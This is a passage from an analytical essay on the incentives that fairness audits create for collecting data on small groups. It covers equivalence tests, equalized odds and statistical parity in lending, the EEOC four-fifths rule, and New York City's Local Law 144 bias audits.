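Drug regulation provides a precedent for reversing the presumption. If a trial finds no significant difference between two versions of a drug, they may be equivalent, or the trial may have been too small to tell. A manufacturer who only has to avoid a significant difference therefore has little reason to run a large trial. In 1987 Schuirmann introduced a test that presumes the difference is too large, so the manufacturer has to prove it is small enough. Huang and Hooker apply the same test to fairness audits of prices, where the firm has to prove that its prices differ between groups by less than the regulator's tolerance.

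The auditor computes the gap and a range of 1.64 standard errors on either side of it. The firm passes if the whole range lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole range lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", which Huang and Hooker say does not count as a pass.

Suppose the bank's tolerance is 5 points and its classifier stays 80% accurate for group A and 72% accurate for group B as the samples grow. With 400 people from A and 25 from B, the range for the gap is about −7 to 23 points, so there is insufficient information. With 400 from each group, the range is about 3 to 13 points, and the verdict is the same. With 1,600 from each, it is 5.5 to 10.5 points, which is entirely above the tolerance, so the bank fails. The bank had not passed with the smaller samples either, so more data hurt it only by removing its chance to argue that the matter is open.

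This metric still measures equality, so a firm can narrow the gap by treating the better-served group worse. Only a sufficiency standard removes the reward for doing that, and choosing between equality and sufficiency is a separate decision from choosing who bears the burden of proof.

A company's audit of its own software shows how much the burden of proof can matter. American health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and Anterior sells a system that recommends either approving a request or passing it to a person for review. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. They allowed error rates to differ by up to 5 points and required the whole 95% range for the difference to lie within that limit.

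The system met this standard for sex, age and an insurance-based indicator of income. For race, Selvaraj and colleagues had only 920 usable cases because they relied on what the clinical documents happened to record. The error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients. After they adjusted for medical guideline and sex, the difference was about 0.3 points in the other direction, with a range from −4.7 to 5.5. They called the evidence on race inconclusive.

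The same data would have easily passed a test that presumes fairness, because the unadjusted difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.80). Requiring proof of fairness gives the company a reason to record race more often. A rough calculation suggests that, if the estimates stayed the same, 200 to 400 more cases with recorded race would bring the adjusted ranges within the tolerance. The company had more than 6,000 cases without usable records.

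The verdict also depended on which range the test used. Huang and Hooker's version, at the usual 5% error rate, uses a 90% range, which is about a sixth narrower than a 95% range. By the same rough calculation, the adjusted results for race would just have passed with it. A regulator who demands proof therefore has to specify the range, or firms will choose the one that suits them.

### When the verdict is "collect more data"

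Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule with four possible answers: repair the model, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing. An auditor looks at the size of the estimated gap, the width of the range around that estimate, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, and the number of people in the smaller group with a positive true label. Only those members count because the rule compares true positive rates. Under this rule, an auditor who finds a large but uncertain gap in a small group should collect more data.

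Fan and Wang applied the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. A simpler rule based only on the size of the gap recommended repairs in 32 of them. The new rule kept that recommendation for 8, changed it to "collect more data" for 20, and changed it to "monitor" for the other 4. In simulations, where they knew the true gaps, the new rule raised a false alarm in 3.7% of cases and missed a real problem in 4.8%. For the simpler rule, the figures were 37.4% and 16.1%.

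The rule did worst when serious unfairness was very rare. In that setting, a version with thresholds tuned on other data had a 54.5% higher loss from both kinds of error than the best possible rule, because it recommended repairs too late. In four other settings, its loss was within 2% of the best. Fan and Wang suggest that rare but serious harms may call for targeted sampling of small groups, pooling outside data, or precautionary policies.

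How "collect more data" affects incentives depends on whether the developer can keep using the model in the meantime. If so, the answer works like a pass until someone collects the data, and the developer of a poor model has an incentive to delay. If the developer has to withdraw the model until the data arrive, the answer works like a fail under the pessimist's test. Setting a deadline for collecting the data is a middle option. Huang and Hooker come close to this option when they recommend that insufficient information should lead to more data collection or to an escalation procedure fixed in advance.

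### The cost of demanding proof

A test that presumes unfairness can fail good models when data are scarce. In the earlier example, a classifier that exceeded the required accuracy by 5 points failed 77% of the time with 25 people and 21% with 400. If the model is better than what a hospital or bank would otherwise use, the delay while the developer gathers evidence harms everyone, including the group the test is meant to protect.

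The problem grows with the number of groups, because the model has to pass for all of them. With 20 groups of 400 people each and a true accuracy of 80% for every group, the model passes only about 1% of the time. It needs about 1,600 people from each group, or 32,000 in total, to pass 99% of the time. In return, an auditor using a test based on exact limits has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true accuracy for any group is below the requirement. This holds however many groups there are, because the model would have to pass for that group too.

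A test that presumes fairness can fail a model that meets the standard, especially when it checks many groups. If 20 groups are all exactly at the required accuracy, each has about a 5% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is 64%. An auditor can reduce this chance by requiring stronger evidence before failing a group, but that makes it even harder to show that the model serves a small group badly.

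Some groups have too few patients to test. A hospital with 15 patients from a minority group cannot test 400 of them, or even the 59 that a developer needs at minimum to prove 95% accuracy. Several hospitals could pool their records, or the auditor could combine related groups, though combining groups can hide differences between them. A developer might instead offer the model only for the groups that passed. The model would then have passed a test that presumes unfairness for everyone it serves, but patients from the smallest groups would go without a tool that might work just as well for them.

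## Fairness constraints that make ignorance costly

A fairness rule can also make data on a small group valuable by reducing profit. Suppose a regulator requires a bank's lending decisions to satisfy a fairness constraint, and the bank always chooses the most profitable way to comply. The bank can improve its predictions with more training examples from a group or more facts about each applicant, and these data are then worth whatever they add to its profit.

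### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a constraint they call equalized odds. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate (here, the proportion of applicants who would repay whom the bank approves) and the same false positive rate (the proportion of applicants who would default whom it approves). If Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the prediction and A the group, then

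P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y)

must be the same for every group a, both when y = 1 and when y = 0. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. An imperfect one has a ROC curve for each group, which shows the highest true positive rate the bank can reach at each false positive rate. The curve is lower for a group whose repayment is harder to predict. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank needs a pair of rates that it can reach in every group. It can reach points below a group's curve by making some decisions at random, so the best it can do is match the lowest curve at each false positive rate. Where one group's curve is lowest, the bank can improve its results across all groups only by making better predictions for that group.

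In an invented example, a bank has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group would repay. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default. At a false positive rate of 10%, it can approve 80% of the applicants in A who would repay, but only 50% of those in B. Each group's ROC curve consists of straight lines connecting this point to the two ends, where the bank approves nobody or everybody. Without a constraint, the bank earns 360 − 90 = 270 units from A and 25 − 10 = 15 from B. Under equalized odds, it must lower A's true positive rate to 50% to match B's, so its profit from A falls to 225 − 90 = 135.

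Suppose better data on B would raise B's curve to the level of A's. The table also includes statistical parity, which requires the bank to approve the same proportion of each group.

| Constraint | Profit with current data | Profit with better data on B | Value of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | 300 | 15 |
| Statistical parity | 271 | 300 | 29 |
| Equal opportunity | 246 | 300 | 54 |
| Equalized odds | 150 | 300 | 150 |

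The data are worth ten times as much under equalized odds as without a constraint, because B's curve limits the bank's decisions about all 1,000 applicants, while only 100 of them belong to B. This ratio is larger for smaller groups.

Under equal opportunity, the bank treats A as before and lowers its cut-off for B until it approves 80% of the good applicants in B. Because it predicts badly for B, it also has to approve 64% of the applicants in B who will default. Hardt and colleagues point out that a badly predicted group is then treated better than a well-predicted one, and the company loses money through its own poor predictions. They consider this right because the company, unlike the applicants, can invest in better prediction.

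They estimated how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness constraints, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. A lender that used one cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, so it had little to gain from learning more about small groups. The lender kept 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under statistical parity.

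The argument assumes that the lender knows its true error rates for each group. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, although it is a serious problem for small groups. They also assume reliable records of who defaulted, and they don't model what better data would cost or how much a lender would buy.

### The job portal

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, make a similar argument about individual candidates. Under their rule, a portal that recommends one person for a job must give a candidate with probability ρ of being the best at least a φρ chance of being recommended. A policymaker sets φ between 0 and 1. When φ is 1, each candidate's chance of being recommended must equal their chance of being the best.

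In the paper's example, one majority candidate has merit 1 and the others have merit 0, and the portal's data show which is which. One of n minority candidates has merit 1 + ε and the rest have merit 0, but the data don't show which one is best. With n = 10 and ε = 0.1, an unconstrained portal recommends the majority candidate with merit 1. If it could identify the best minority candidate, it could recommend someone with merit 1.1, so the information is worth 0.1.

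A portal with φ = 1 can never recommend the majority candidate, who is certainly not the best. It has to pick one of the ten minority candidates at random, which gives it 1.1/10 = 0.11 on average. The same information is worth 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99 to this portal. For φ between 0 and 1, it is worth 0.1 + 0.89φ.

The difference matters just as much for partial information. Suppose interviews could narrow the ten minority candidates to five. The fair portal would double its average result to 0.22. The unconstrained portal would gain nothing, because it would still recommend the majority candidate. Information about the minority candidates would improve its result only if it could then identify the best one with a probability of more than 91%.

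The example depends on the best minority candidate being better than the best majority candidate. If the best minority candidate's merit were 0.9, both portals would recommend the majority candidate, and neither would try to learn more. The portal must also report its uncertainty accurately. It could otherwise go on as before by claiming certainty that no minority candidate had a merit above 0.9, so Singh and colleagues would ideally like the model behind such claims to be open to audit.

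They leave open whether a fairer portal always gains more from additional information. With perfect information it gains at least as much, because both portals then recommend the best candidate and the fairer one started no higher. With partial information it can gain less. Suppose one candidate has merit 1 and another is equally likely to have merit 2 or 0. The average merit of the recommended candidate is then 1 for both portals. A weak test moves the second candidate's chance of having merit 2 to either 60% or 40%. The unconstrained portal recommends that candidate after a good result and the other after a bad one, which raises its average to 1.1. The fair portal must split its recommendations 60 to 40 in favor of whichever candidate is more likely to be better, so its average rises only to 1.02.

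### Correcting records and buying data

A firm may have wrong data on a group rather than too little. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) model a firm that scores applicants and accepts those above a cut-off, which can differ between two groups. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. The firm gains from accepting qualified applicants and loses from accepting unqualified ones. But it learns from records in which earlier staff marked some qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified.

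Without a constraint, the firm sets the cut-off for that group too high and loses some profit there, but its decisions about the other group stay the same. The loss is small if the group is small. In the bank example, such errors in B's records could cost the bank at most the 15 units it earns from B.

A fairness constraint ties the two cut-offs together, so the firm also becomes too strict with the majority. Liao and Naghizadeh conclude that the constraint gives the firm more reason to correct the records. They prove that the errors raise both cut-offs and that, under statistical parity or equal true positive rates, these errors never increase profit. But they do not prove that the loss is larger than it would be without a constraint.

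Requiring equal false positive rates can have the opposite effect. When staff mark good payers as unqualified, they distort the false positive rate that the lender has to match, which can shift its cut-offs in a profitable direction. In an experiment with the same credit scores, where Black applicants made up 12% of the two groups studied, these errors could raise the lender's total profit, in which case the lender would lose money by correcting its records.

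Other firms lack records of who belongs to which group. *Trading-off price for data quality to achieve fair online allocation* (Molina, Loiseau and colleagues, 2023) models a company that decides, one user at a time, whether to show them something desirable, such as a job advertisement. The company cannot see a user's group but can buy information about it, for instance from a data broker. At the end, it incurs a penalty that grows with the imbalance between groups among the users it selected. The model assumes that users are independent draws from one population, that the company knows all prices and the penalty in advance, and that it knows from past data what each piece of information implies on average.

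In one of their calculations, half the users are men and half are women, and one group is more valuable to the company on average. With no penalty, the company never buys information about group membership. As the penalty rises, the company buys this information for some users and eventually for all. When the information becomes more expensive, the company buys less of it and its selection becomes less balanced. The company already sees how valuable each user is, so it buys only information about group membership.

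Another of their examples is closer to the bank's problem. One data source identifies the valuable users in the first group, and another does the same for the second group. The company can consult only one source per user. Without a penalty, either source alone earns it 0.25 units per user, and access to the other adds nothing. With a heavy penalty for imbalance, a company with only one source does best by selecting nobody, which earns it nothing. It can earn 0.25 again by switching between the two sources, so the penalty makes data on the neglected group essential.

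A regulator could instead intervene in the market for data. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) examines a rule that balances the data produced on different groups. In the limit of unlimited data on every group, a buyer is no worse off under the rule, because the value of additional data levels off. This is reassuring about large markets, but the difficult cases are groups for which data remain scarce.

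### Complying without better data

The bank in the example can also comply with equalized odds by making worse lending decisions for group A. To bring A's true positive rate down to 50%, it could ignore the scores of 43% of A's applicants and approve a random tenth of that 43%. The bank would then refuse loans to 135 people who would have repaid, and nobody in B would gain. This is the levelling down that Tomar measured in census data. The refusals are deliberate errors, so equalized odds fails the second half of incentive compatibility.

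Supporters of the constraint can reply that levelling down is expensive for the bank, which gives it a reason to buy better data. Whether this works depends on the price of the data. If the data cost less than 15 units, the bank would buy them anyway. If they cost between 15 and 150, it buys them only because of the constraint. If they cost more than 150, it keeps refusing good applicants from A indefinitely. The same happens if no available data could improve predictions for B, as when the difference between the groups is what Chen and colleagues call noise. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a finished classifier only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

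The bank may be able to stop serving group B. It would then earn 270 units from A, more than the 150 it earns by complying. If it can do this, better data on B are worth only 300 − 270 = 30 units to it. That is still twice their value without a constraint, but if the data cost 100 units, the bank will drop B instead of buying them. A regulator can forbid the bank to reject every applicant from B, but will find it harder to stop the bank from closing branches where members of B live.

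Random decisions satisfy equalized odds with no data. If the bank approved 30% of applicants by lottery, the true and false positive rates would both be 30% in every group. In the example, the bank is deterred only because this would lose money. A public agency that doesn't bear the losses from its own mistakes would have much less reason to collect data.

### Equal selection rates

Another weakness of statistical parity, Hardt and colleagues note, is that a bank can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, provided the percentages match. They add that this can happen without bad intent when the bank has little or no training data on the second group. For example, a bank would satisfy statistical parity if it selected 45% of group A by credit score and 45% of group B by lottery.

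Parity can also require the bank to make errors knowingly. Suppose that 80% of the 900 applicants from A and 40% of the 100 from B would repay, and the bank knows who they are. If it lends only to them, it fails parity because it approves 80% of A and 40% of B. The most profitable way to comply is to approve another 40 members of B whom it knows will default. This costs 80 units, but the alternative is to refuse 360 applicants from A who would repay. To pass, the bank must therefore replace a perfect classifier with a deliberately wrong one, which the second half of incentive compatibility rules out. The 40 borrowers may suffer too, since a default brings fees and a worse credit record.

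The same constraint can make data on B worthless. Suppose the bank knows only the two averages. Without a constraint, it approves all of A, where the average loan is profitable, and none of B. Learning exactly who in B would repay would earn it 40 units. Under parity, its best choice is to approve everyone, even with perfect data on B. Refusing one future defaulter in B would save 2 units, but the bank would also have to refuse nine members of A, losing 3.6 units. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis in which requiring parity similarly reduced firms' incentives to invest in accuracy and could leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

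The strongest defence of statistical parity is that the records may be wrong. If past staff marked good payers from group B as defaulters, the bank counts some correct decisions as errors. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, statistical parity was the only one of the constraints that still held on the true data when either group's labels contained errors.

### Groups that differ in risk

Equalized odds gives the bank a reason to learn more about B because it requires equal error rates for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object that error rates can differ even when a decision maker predicts equally well for both groups.

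Suppose a court correctly estimates every defendant's risk of committing a violent crime and detains everyone whose risk is above 25%. In one group, half the defendants have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 30%. In another, 80% have a risk of 10% and 20% have a risk of 30%. Among those who would not have committed a violent crime, the court detains 44% of the first group and 16% of the second. It applied the same cut-off to everyone, and the difference comes entirely from the share of each group above it.

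Corbett-Davies and Goel found this pattern in data from Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, but the risk scores were about equally informative for both groups. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. A court that took the gap in false positive rates as a sign of missing data would find no support for that in this measure.

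They also found that a court could close the gap in false positive rates by discarding information. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into ever larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average risk. Fewer Black defendants were then above the fixed 25% cut-off, and the false positive rates became equal when the chance of ranking a pair correctly had dropped to 57%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. A constraint on false positive rates alone can therefore reward a court for using less information.

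This objection is weaker against equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. Merging defendants also reduced the proportion of actual reoffenders above the cut-off, so it might not satisfy both conditions. If the court could set a separate cut-off for each group, it would also have better ways to equalise false positive rates than discarding information, but American constitutional law makes it hard for government bodies to base decisions explicitly on race.

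Hardt and colleagues could also reply that better information can help even when ignorance did not cause the gap. As predictions approach perfection, both kinds of error approach zero in every group, and so does the accuracy lost to the constraint. But if such information doesn't exist, the court or bank has to keep treating people with the same risk differently.

### Better information instead of lower cut-offs

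Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proposes collecting more information about applicants from the disadvantaged group and keeping the same cut-off for everyone, a policy Reich calls affirmative information. The reason is that a lender with limited information pulls each applicant's score towards the group average. In Reich's model, an applicant with true ability a from a group with average μ has an expected score of

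(1 − γ)μ + γa,

where γ is the proportion of the variation in ability that the lender's data explain. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the group averages are 0 and −1. Two applicants with an ability of 1 then have expected scores of 0.5 and 0, although they are equally creditworthy. If the lender gathers enough data on the second group to raise its γ to 0.8, that applicant's expected score rises to 0.6.

Reich tested the idea on a US census survey, predicting who would manage to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The two groups were people with education beyond high school, 93% of whom paid, and people without it, 89% of whom paid. The basic score used only assets, debts and monthly income. Reich then added many more variables for the less educated group, but no more people. The new variables included food security, family structure and use of social programmes, and they reduced the group's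 mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.092.

Lowering only the less educated group's cut-off raised its true positive rate more than the additional information did. But a lender that has to lower one cut-off will reconsider both. When Reich let the lender choose the most profitable cut-offs, equalising true positive rates helped the less educated group modestly and hurt the other. The additional information helped the less educated group more, except when defaults were relatively cheap, and left the other group's rate roughly unchanged. Once a default cost about 45 times what a good loan earned, a lender equalising the rates through cut-offs could no longer make a profit and stopped lending.

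Better information can also harm the group it describes. When a lender accepts almost everyone, more accurate scores mainly help it identify applicants to refuse, and the true positive rate may fall. The less educated applicants in this experiment would also have to disclose far more about their private lives than the others.

Reich's comparison leaves out the cost of the information. In the bank example, better data on group B are worth 15 units to an unconstrained bank. If the data cost 40 units, that bank will not collect them unless someone subsidises the work or the law requires it.

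## Hiring rules that excuse small numbers

American employers have long had a legal reason to record the race and sex of job applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black applicants more often than white ones. The Court held that such requirements can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this unequal effect disparate impact, or adverse impact.

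Employers then needed to know how large a difference counted. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies answered this in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

### The four-fifths rule

The metric in the Guidelines is a ratio of selection rates, where a group's selection rate is the proportion of its applicants whom the employer hires:

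impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Under section 4 of the Guidelines, the EEOC (1978) and its partners generally regard a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio that way. An employer whose ratio is below four fifths has not automatically broken the law. It can still defend the procedure, usually with a validity study showing that the test or interview measures something the job requires.

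The agencies allowed exceptions in both directions. A ratio above four fifths can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a lower ratio might not count if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

Suppose an employer hires 100 of 200 majority applicants and 3 of 10 minority applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.6. A standard test of significance divides the difference by its standard error:

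z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here z is 0.20/0.162, or about 1.2. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 22% of the time, well short of the usual standard of 5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96.

The employer then advertises more widely and attracts 100 minority applicants, of whom it hires 30. The ratio is still 0.6, but z is now 0.20/0.061, or about 3.3, which chance would produce about once in a thousand times. The employer can no longer use small numbers to excuse the disparity, even though it has not changed its selection procedure and has hired 30 minority applicants instead of 3.

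The rules excuse small numbers because the ratio alone is unreliable in small samples. The next table gives the chance that an employer falls below four fifths, and the chance that it does so with a significant difference. It assumes the employer always hires exactly 100 of 200 majority applicants. A fair employer hires minority applicants at the same underlying rate of 50%, while an unequal one hires them at 30%. The figures are calculated from the binomial distribution.

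| Minority applicants | Fair employer, below four fifths | Unequal employer, below four fifths | Fair employer, below and significant | Unequal employer, below and significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 65% | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | 2% | 98% | 1% | 97% |

If the agencies looked only at the ratio, recruiting more minority applicants would cut a fair employer's risk of a false alarm from 17% to 2%. Requiring statistical significance as well lowers that risk to about 1% with either number of applicants, so the fair employer no longer has this reason to recruit. For the unequal employer, recruiting more raises the risk of being flagged from 15% to 97%. A test that presumes fairness usually gives such an employer a reason to keep its numbers small, and here it discourages the employer from attracting minority applicants as well as from counting them.

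The agencies also offered a check that needs no statistics. In an example from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The agencies generally consider it inappropriate to demand a validity study when one person makes that much difference, unless the lower rate persists over time. In the example with 10 minority applicants, the same change would still leave the minority rate lower, at 40% compared with 49.5%, so that employer would have to rely on the lack of statistical significance.

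### Recruiting that changes who applies

Section 4 also makes an exception for employers that recruit more widely. A low ratio may not count as adverse impact when "special recruiting or other programs" have made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical of that group's usual applicants.

Suppose the employer usually gets 10 minority applicants and hires 5 of them, the same 50% rate as for the majority. It then runs a recruitment campaign in neighbourhoods where few people have the relevant experience. The campaign brings in another 90 minority applicants, and the employer hires 25 of them. It has hired 30 of 100 minority applicants in total, so its impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.6 even though it has six times as many minority hires. Without the exception, this lower ratio would count as evidence of discrimination.

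The exception covers changes in the kind of people who apply. It doesn't help the employer in the first example, whose 90 additional applicants were much like the original 10 and had the same 30% chance of a job. The larger sample only revealed an existing difference, so incentive compatibility does not rule out the worse result.

The two employers end with identical totals of 100 out of 200 and 30 out of 100. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know which applicants came through the campaign and how those from the usual sources fared. Even then, only 10 applicants came from the usual sources. An employer whose underlying rate for minority applicants is 30% would hire at least 5 out of 10 about 15% of the time, so a good result among them is weak evidence that the campaign explains the low ratio. The rule also allows the agencies to accept that explanation but doesn't require them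 to, so an employer planning a campaign can't be sure they will.

### Why staying small is not a safe strategy

An employer that suspects a problem with its hiring could try to limit the number of minority applicants. Several provisions make this less attractive than it would be under the significance test alone.

The agencies may combine evidence over a longer period, or use results from a similar employer that applied the same procedure in the same way. If the first employer has 200 majority and 10 minority applicants every year, and the selection rates stay at 50% and 30%, z grows with the square root of the number of years, from 1.2 after one year to 1.7 after two and 2.1 after three. Recruiting few minority applicants would delay a significant result by only two years. The delay would be longer for an employer that rarely hires or frequently changes its procedure.

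Under section 15 of the Guidelines, an employer with too few selections to determine the impact should continue keeping records on each part of the process until it has enough selections, or until the job has changed substantially. This resembles the "collect more data" verdict in Fan and Wang's rule, except that the employer can keep using the procedure in the meantime.

The agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer has not kept the required data and has fewer members of the group in the job than their share of the relevant labour market would suggest. This comes close to the first half of incentive compatibility, since an employer without data no longer passes automatically. But an employer whose workforce matches the labour market can lose its records without facing that inference, even if its latest test excludes one group far more than another.

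Section 4 also allows the agencies to find adverse impact even when the impact ratio is above four-fifths, if the employer's actions have discouraged applicants disproportionately by race or sex. But the Guidelines do not treat recruitment as a selection procedure, so no impact ratio applies to an employer's choice of where to advertise. Someone who objects to that choice must show what the employer did and whom it kept away, which is hard because people who never applied leave few records.

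The smallest groups receive less protection. Employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year on each group that makes up at least 2% of either the labour force in the area or the applicable workforce. A group with 9,000 workers in a labour force of 500,000 makes up only 1.8%, so an employer can leave it out of the yearly check unless it makes up at least 2% of the applicable workforce. Title VII has no such threshold, so members of the group can still sue.

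The labour-force threshold at least avoids one bad incentive. An employer cannot push a group below 2% by attracting fewer applicants from it, because the group's share depends on who lives and works in the area. Taking a group's weight from the population instead of the sample would solve the same problem in Kearns and colleagues' metric. New York City does not base its threshold on the labour force.

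### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The employer must also notify candidates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the bias calculation, which follows section 4 of the federal Guidelines.

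For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most-selected category. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor divides the proportion of each category that scored above the whole sample's median by the highest such proportion. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. With two sexes and the seven racial and ethnic categories on the federal EEO-1 form, an annual workforce report, there are 14 combinations.

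The city sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite that figure in a lawsuit. Pressure on employers therefore comes from publicity and other laws.

An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the audit's data, so whether a group can be left out depends on who applied. Suppose a tool has screened 10,000 people, and 150 of them (1.5%) are Native American women. The auditor may omit their impact ratio. If a recruiting campaign brings in 60 more, they make up 2.1% of the data and the auditor has to include them. An employer that expects a poor ratio for this group has a reason not to run the campaign.

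A category's percentage of the people audited is also a poor guide to how reliable its selection rate is. In an audit of 200 people, the auditor must include a category with 4 members because it reaches 2%, although the standard error of its selection rate is about 25 percentage points if the true rate is 50%. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor may leave out a category with 1,999 members, for which the standard error is about 1 point at the same true rate. A threshold based on the number of people would track reliability better, though it would also create an incentive to keep categories just below that number.

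Tiny categories can distort impact ratios, which is a sound reason to leave them out. If a tool selects 8 of 10 people in the smallest category, that 80% rate becomes the standard for every other category, and a category with a 50% rate gets an impact ratio of 0.63. Omitting the ten people may raise that ratio to 1.0. With more small categories, it is more likely that one will have an unusually high rate by chance and make all the others look badly treated.

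The exclusion hides less than it appears to. According to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, the summary must still give the number of applicants in an excluded category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving them out. If the excluded category has a selection rate of 20% and the most-selected category has a rate of 50%, a reader can work out the ratio of 0.4. The employer gains mainly because that ratio stays out of the main table, where a journalist or job applicant is most likely to look.

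### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios but reports their number. The rule doesn't limit that number or require the auditor to report how many of these applicants the tool selected.

Leaving out applicants who don't state their group matters more than the 2% exclusion, because a reader can't reconstruct the missing ratios. Suppose the tool selects 200 of the 400 applicants who say they belong to group A, and 45 of the 100 who say they belong to group B. The rates are 50% and 45%, for a reassuring impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants gave no answer, and suppose they all belong to B. If the tool selected 15 of them, the true rate for B is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected none of them, the ratio is 0.45. If it selected all of them, B's rate is 72.5%, well above A's.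 The published count of 100 shows that the result is uncertain, but not in which direction it might be wrong.

The ratio of 0.9 would be about right if people who withhold their race had the same chance of selection as others in their group. Nobody can check this from the published summary. Requiring the summary to include the selection rate for the unknown category would help. If that rate were close to the overall rate, it would rule out the more extreme possibilities, although the groups within the unknown category could still have different rates.

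An employer that never asks applicants for demographic data must still be audited. If historical data are too sparse for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but must explain why and describe how the test data were produced. Unlike the federal agencies, however, the city can't infer adverse impact from missing records. An employer can therefore let its response rate fall without making its impact ratios worse, and a low response rate can also push a small category below 2% of the usable data.

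### What employers have published

A simpler problem is that few employers publish an audit at all. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

Those good results may reflect who chose to publish. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' considerable discretion in deciding whether the law covers their software may explain why so few low ratios appeared. An employer without an audit may have no such tool, may have concluded that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

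New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. The city department had reviewed the same companies and found one. It had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Applicants may not know that software screened them, so a system that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

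These findings concern whether employers publish, and an employer that publishes nothing has no need to keep a category below 2% or encourage applicants to withhold their race. The findings are not evidence that any employer did either, and the incentives to do so remain inferences from the wording of the rule.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal policy on the four-fifths rule has changed sharply since April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC has since decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, a different part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money.

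The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The department's lawyers would use a disparity only as evidence of intentional discrimination and would presume that ordinary tests and background checks are related to the job.

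Their argument is also about incentives, but it concerns how employers change their decisions rather than their data. An employer that hires 100 of 200 majority applicants and 30 of 100 minority applicants can reach the four-fifths threshold by rejecting 25 of the majority applicants it would otherwise have hired. This lowers the majority's selection rate to 37.5% and raises the impact ratio to 0.8, but no minority applicant benefits. The impact ratio rewards this levelling down, just as equality-based metrics do.

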